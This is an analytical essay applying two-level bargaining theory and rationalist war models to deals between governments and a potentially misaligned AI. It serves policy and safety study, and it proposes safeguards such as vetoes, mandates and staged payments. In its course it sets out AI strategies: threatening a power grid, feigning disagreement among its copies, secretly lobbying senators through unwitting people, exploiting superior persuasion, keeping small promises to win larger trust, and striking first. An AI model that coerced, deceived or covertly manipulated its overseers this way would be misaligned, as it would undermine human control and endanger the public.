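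Suppose the AI gains B if it accepts a deal that is then ratified, loses L if it accepts and ratification fails, and gets O if it refuses. If the chance of ratification is q, accepting is worth qB − (1 − q)L on average, so the AI should accept if q is at least (O + L)/(B + L).

With B = 10, L = 5 and O = 2, the threshold for q is 7/15, or about 0.47. If the deal needs three independent approvals and each is 75 percent likely, the chance of getting all three is q = 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42. The AI refuses because q is below the threshold, even though each ratifier would probably have said yes. If the officials raise B to 12, the threshold falls to about 0.41 and the AI accepts.

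But a more generous offer may be harder to ratify. If the added concessions lower the chance of each approval from 75 to 74 percent, q falls below 0.41 and the AI refuses again.

The approvals may not be independent. If all three ratifiers rely on the same intelligence briefing, they may all approve or all refuse, in which case q is 0.75 and the AI would accept even the original offer. But a clause that wins over one chamber can antagonise another, and in the worst case q is 0.25. The AI therefore needs to know how the ratifiers' votes are related, as well as how each is likely to vote.

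If the deal fails, the AI has to decide whether the officials cheated or lost the vote. Suppose the AI was 80 percent confident beforehand that the officials were sincere. Sincere officials fail 58 percent of the time in the three-approval example, and insincere ones make sure the deal fails. After a failure, the AI should still be about 70 percent confident that the officials were sincere. If it had expected sincere officials to fail only 5 percent of the time, its confidence would fall to about 17 percent.

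Officials who admit beforehand that ratification is doubtful therefore keep more of the AI's trust if it fails. But the same admission lowers q, so the AI may not accept the deal.

The AI may also doubt that the vote took place as reported. A foreign government can send its own diplomats to watch the Senate, but an AI may know only what its developers let it read, and they could show it a forged record.

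### Ratifiers who disagree about the danger

Putnam expects people to accept more deals when they would lose more from failure. This should still hold for a deal with an AI, but only if ratifiers believe the deal would reduce the danger. Suppose people would lose 100 points in an attack by the AI and 5 points by accepting the deal, and three senators make different forecasts.

| What the senator believes about the AI | Chance of attack without a deal | Chance of attack with a deal | Expected harm avoided | Vote |
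|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is nearly harmless | 2% | 1% | 1 | no |
| It is dangerous but would keep a bargain | 40% | 20% | 20 | yes |
| It is dangerous and would cheat | 80% | 78% | 2 | no |

Frightening evidence could move votes in either direction, since it might persuade one senator that a deal is necessary and another that no deal would be safe.

Senators may also disagree about what would happen if they rejected the deal. Officials might leave the AI running or try to shut it down, and a senator who thinks a shutdown would work has little reason to make concessions in exchange for restraint. Greek voters disagreed in a similar way in 2015 about whether a No vote would lead to new talks or to leaving the euro. With an AI, there may be no past case to settle the disagreement.

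Putnam thinks publicity usually makes agreement harder because it draws in people who have less to lose if the talks fail. He thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks. It's less clear that publicity would have this effect in talks with an AI that could damage everyone's electricity supply, since the public might have more to lose than the officials realise.

### Does the AI have ratifiers of its own?

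In Putnam's model, both sides need domestic ratification (Level II). An AI might not need it if a single system makes and carries out every decision. Its promises could then be more reliable than a president's, but it couldn't credibly blame internal opposition for refusing a bad deal. Putnam observes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have the same disadvantage.

An AI may run as thousands of copies. Copies with the same training may want the same things and still act differently, because they have different instructions or have never heard of the deal. If the agreement depends on all of them leaving the power grid alone, any copy that can attack the grid is in effect a ratifier. The AI could also falsely claim that its copies disagree in order to get better terms, and humans would find this hard to check.

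The AI also can't bind a later model with different goals, and the company may replace it within months. The company could also cause the AI's side to default by retraining the model that made the promise. A deal would have to specify which systems it covers and what happens when the company changes them.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) provides some early evidence on whether AI agents keep their promises. It examines 525 promises to send money or products that AI agents emailed each other in simulated markets. The agents kept 31.5 percent of the promises in neutral emails and 56.9 percent of those in emails that the researchers classed as misaligned.

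The agents kept only about a third of their promises. Deliberate deceit doesn't seem to explain most of the failures, since neutral promises were kept less often than those in misaligned emails, though only 58 of the 525 promises came from misaligned emails. The agents may simply have forgotten or changed their plans. They ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, and a system capable of threatening a power grid would probably be better at following through. Still, the result is a reason to test whether an AI can keep its promises separately from whether it intends to.

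### Who would read the other side better?

According to Putnam, governments often misjudge each other's domestic politics. An AI might do much better, because it could read every senator's every speech and recorded vote and compare them with local polls. Few embassies have the staff to do this.

An AI would still lack information that people had kept private, such as the promises Jon Kyl collected to vote against the test ban. Reading polls faster would not help either if the polls were as misleading as those before Colombia's referendum.

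If the AI read its opponents accurately, it would be less likely to accept a deal that would fail ratification. But officials could no longer gain by exaggerating how hard their legislature was to please, and the AI could hold out for the best terms that 67 senators would accept.

Humans would know much less about the AI. It holds no elections, and it may have good reason to hide what it wants and what it can do. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to a costly fight, but that they may fail to find it because each has private information and an incentive to misrepresent that information.

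One of Fearon's examples is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had studied the Russian forces closely and had a plan to defeat them. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a mere claim, and explaining the plan would have helped them prepare.

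An AI that had found a way into the power grid would face the same problem. Officials could dismiss its claim as a bluff if it offered no proof, but if it proved the claim, they could repair the fault. This problem is one source of the loss L, and officials may therefore underestimate the AI until it attacks.

### Power that grows while the legislature deliberates

Two-level theory usually treats each side's strength as fixed while an agreement awaits ratification. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in seven weeks but took eight months over New START. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. An AI could therefore gain access to much more computing power between the signature and the vote.

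Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how to calculate the least a potential attacker will accept instead of fighting. If it would win with probability p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of what is in dispute, it must get at least p(1 − d). Suppose the AI has a 40 percent chance of winning and a conflict would destroy a fifth of the value. It will then accept 32 points out of 100, so a deal that gives it 35 leaves both sides better off than fighting. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 50 percent before the ratification vote, it will want at least 40 and will no longer accept the deal.

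Powell argues that large and rapid shifts in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100 points a year for two years, and the AI would have a 20 percent chance of winning a conflict this year. A conflict would destroy 20 points in each year, and the winner would take the rest. If the humans fight now, they can expect 80 percent of the remaining 80 points each year, or 128 in total.

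If the humans wait, they can get at most all 100 points this year and whatever the AI leaves them next year. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 60 percent, it will demand 48 points, and the humans can get up to 152 over the two years, so they should wait. If its chance rises to 95 percent, it will demand 76, and the humans can get at most 124. In that case they do better by fighting now, unless the AI can bind itself not to use its new strength. That promise is especially hard to believe because an AI can have copies and successors.

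*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies similar reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A government might also attack a rival to prevent it from making a deal with an AI, if it thought the deal would make the rival much stronger. The rival and the AI could then agree on everything and still fail to avoid a conflict.

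A first-strike advantage would make a peaceful bargain even harder to sustain. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He shows that no peaceful bargain is self-enforcing if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose the AI would win 50 percent of the time if it attacked first and 10 percent of the time if humans did, a difference of 40 points. If fighting would set each side back the equivalent of 15 points, their combined loss would be only 30, so neither could trust the other to wait.

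Expecting to deal with each other again doesn't solve this problem, because the loser may not survive. That limits Salib and Goldstein's argument that many small trades would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. A public ratification debate could add to the danger, because the AI would know from the date of the vote when its protection might fail.

### An AI that lobbies the ratifiers

Negotiators often try to influence the other side's domestic politics directly. Putnam mentions Japanese officials visiting Congress and British diplomats lobbying Irish-American leaders. During talks with Italy in 1977, the International Monetary Fund consulted unions and left-wing leaders, then reworked its proposal to emphasise long-term investment while keeping its short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support collapsed when the party's factions quarrelled.

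An AI could approach many more people than a diplomat can. Putnam points out that a concession helps ratification most if it benefits undecided ratifiers, even if other concessions would be worth more to the country. An AI seven votes short in the Senate might offer medical research to a hospital in one undecided senator's state and cheaper electricity to a factory in another's. If it were good at such work, the offers might take very little of its resources.

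An AI might also be unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who could earn bonuses of £1,000.

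AI moved opinions by 6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters practised against the AI with a coaching tool, the AI still moved opinions by 4 points more than they did. It also moved opinions by about 6 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

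The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When held to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A legislature could therefore hear an AI only in public, strictly limit the length of its answers, and allow time to check them.

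When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A single conversation would therefore matter most just before a vote. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, though an AI could talk to the same person every day.

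It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to senators. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about questions that would not decide their careers. Senators can consult colleagues they have trusted for years, and other people can use AI to prepare arguments against the deal.

Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Previous studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, but such a label doesn't reveal the writer's interests. A senator who knew the message came from the AI whose protection he was voting on might react very differently.

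Putnam calls the effect of foreign pressure on domestic politics "reverberation", and it helped leaders reach agreement at the 1978 Bonn summit. But he thinks pressure is more likely to backfire if people see its source as an adversary. A misaligned AI would clearly be an adversary, so if it threatened to cut off electricity, senators might unite against any deal.

Putnam expects such backlashes to be fairly rare, because foreigners avoid pressure that they know will hurt them. For the same reason, a capable AI might avoid open threats and instead lobby through people who did not know they were helping it. If a journalist discovered the secret lobbying, it could backfire more than open threats would.

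### Are vetoes worth having?

Each extra veto makes a human promise less credible and slower to take effect. In the AI's calculation, adding the third approval lowers q from 0.56 to 0.42, enough to make it refuse a deal it would otherwise accept. While the ratifiers deliberate, the AI may grow stronger and want better terms. It might even prefer delay, and to gain time it would need to influence only the 34 senators who can block a treaty. A deal with no veto would not give it that opportunity.

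On the other hand, the AI might deceive the negotiators or win them over. They would spend weeks talking to it, while the conversations in the persuasion experiments lasted about 14 minutes. Negotiators also have interests of their own. Putnam notes that leaders may want an agreement because it makes them popular, and that negotiators on opposite sides often help each other succeed at home. An AI could give an official it favored a series of small successes. Company executives might accept poor terms to keep a profitable system running.

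A bad deal with an AI could also be impossible to undo. Congress can repeal a tariff cut, but it may not be able to take back computers that a deal gave to an AI if the AI has learned to defend them.

The value of a veto depends on how well it separates good deals from bad ones. Suppose 20 percent of the deals negotiators bring home are bad, and each ratifier independently approves a good deal 75 percent of the time and a bad one 50 percent of the time.

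| Approvals needed | Good deals that pass | Bad deals that pass | Share of approved deals that are bad | Best choice if a bad deal's harm, relative to a good deal's benefit, is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20% | less than 2 times |
| One | 75% | 50% | 14% | 2 to 3 times |
| Two | 56% | 25% | 10% | 3 to 4.5 times |
| Three | 42% | 12.5% | 7% | more than 4.5 times |

If a bad deal could let an AI take over, its harm would be far more than 4.5 times the benefit of a good deal, so three vetoes would be worth having even though they would block some good deals. If the deal only committed a company to spend $4,000, even one veto might not be worth having.

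The calculation assumes that the AI will accept a deal regardless of how many approvals the deal needs, and that when a good deal fails, humans lose only its benefit. If the alternative is a likely attack, losing 58 percent of good deals is much more serious. The calculation also assumes that the ratifiers make mistakes independently. If all three rely on evidence that the AI has falsified, the second and third may approve every bad deal that the first approved, and they would still reject some good ones for political reasons. A veto is therefore much more useful if the ratifier has its own experts and information.

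Vetoes seem most valuable for promises that humans can't take back, such as giving an AI control over its own computers. They do more harm than good for small payments that humans could stop or afford to lose.

### Terms that ratifiers and an AI could both accept

A legislature could keep control without delaying a deal by voting before the talks. Congress could set a maximum payment, forbid certain concessions and let officials conclude any deal within those limits. American negotiators had this kind of authority to cut tariffs in the Kennedy Round. If an AI deal then needed one more approval, which had a 75 percent chance of being granted, q would be well above the AI's threshold of 0.47. The limits would also reduce the damage a deceived negotiator could do.

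But an AI that knew the maximum the mandate allowed could demand it. Congress could keep the figure secret, though it would have to trust everyone who knew it. A detailed mandate might also rule out a deal that both sides would have accepted, as Putnam warns about binding instructions. And Congress could revoke the mandate, so an AI would still have to consider whether the majority that passed it was likely to last.

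Small deals are another way to begin. They help if they need fewer approvals or if the AI can take part without revealing much about itself. For example, a company can pay for one piece of safety research without asking Congress. Small size alone doesn't help, because if B, L and O all fall to a tenth of their former size, the threshold remains 0.47.

A record of kept promises would give each side some evidence about the other, but only about promises of similar size. A company that pays $4,000 on time may still fail to pay $4 billion if its board refuses. A misaligned AI might keep small promises so that humans would trust it with something it wanted more.

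The two sides could also carry out a large deal in stages, so that neither risks everything. Congress voted on every payment for North Korea's fuel oil, but it would be safer for a legislature to approve the whole schedule once. Each payment could then follow automatically when independent inspectors confirmed that the AI had done its part, unless the legislature voted to stop.

What the AI receives at each stage matters as much as the timing. In Powell's model, a concession makes an adversary stronger and leads to new demands. Giving the AI computing power could have this effect. Money held in trust for the AI, or a stored copy of it that nobody runs, would strengthen it much less.

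Removing the risk of exposure would change the AI's decision more than a modest increase in the payment would. If L is zero, the threshold in the example falls from 0.47 to 0.2, and the AI would accept the original offer whether the deal needed three independent approvals or five. Officials could negotiate over general descriptions of what the AI might reveal, and wait until after the vote to ask for the evidence or connect the AI to any new computers.

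The ratifiers might reject a deal on those terms because they would not know what they were getting. Independent evaluators could examine the evidence on an isolated computer and tell the legislature only whether it was genuine. The AI would have to trust the evaluators not to pass on anything else. Alternatively, a company could promise to reward any AI if records later show that it cooperated. An AI could accept that offer without telling anyone, but it might have to wait years for the reward.

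A time limit could make approval easier, because ratifiers would risk less. For agreements among states to limit AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months partly because a rival might be able to build a data centre in that time.

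These terms would be riskier in a deal with an AI. Finke notes that companies could use the last months of an agreement to prepare for its end and to lobby against renewal, and an AI could do the same. If humans gave the AI notice that they would stop protecting it, it would have four months to strike first. It would have less reason to do so if some of the benefits, such as a stored copy, outlasted the agreement.
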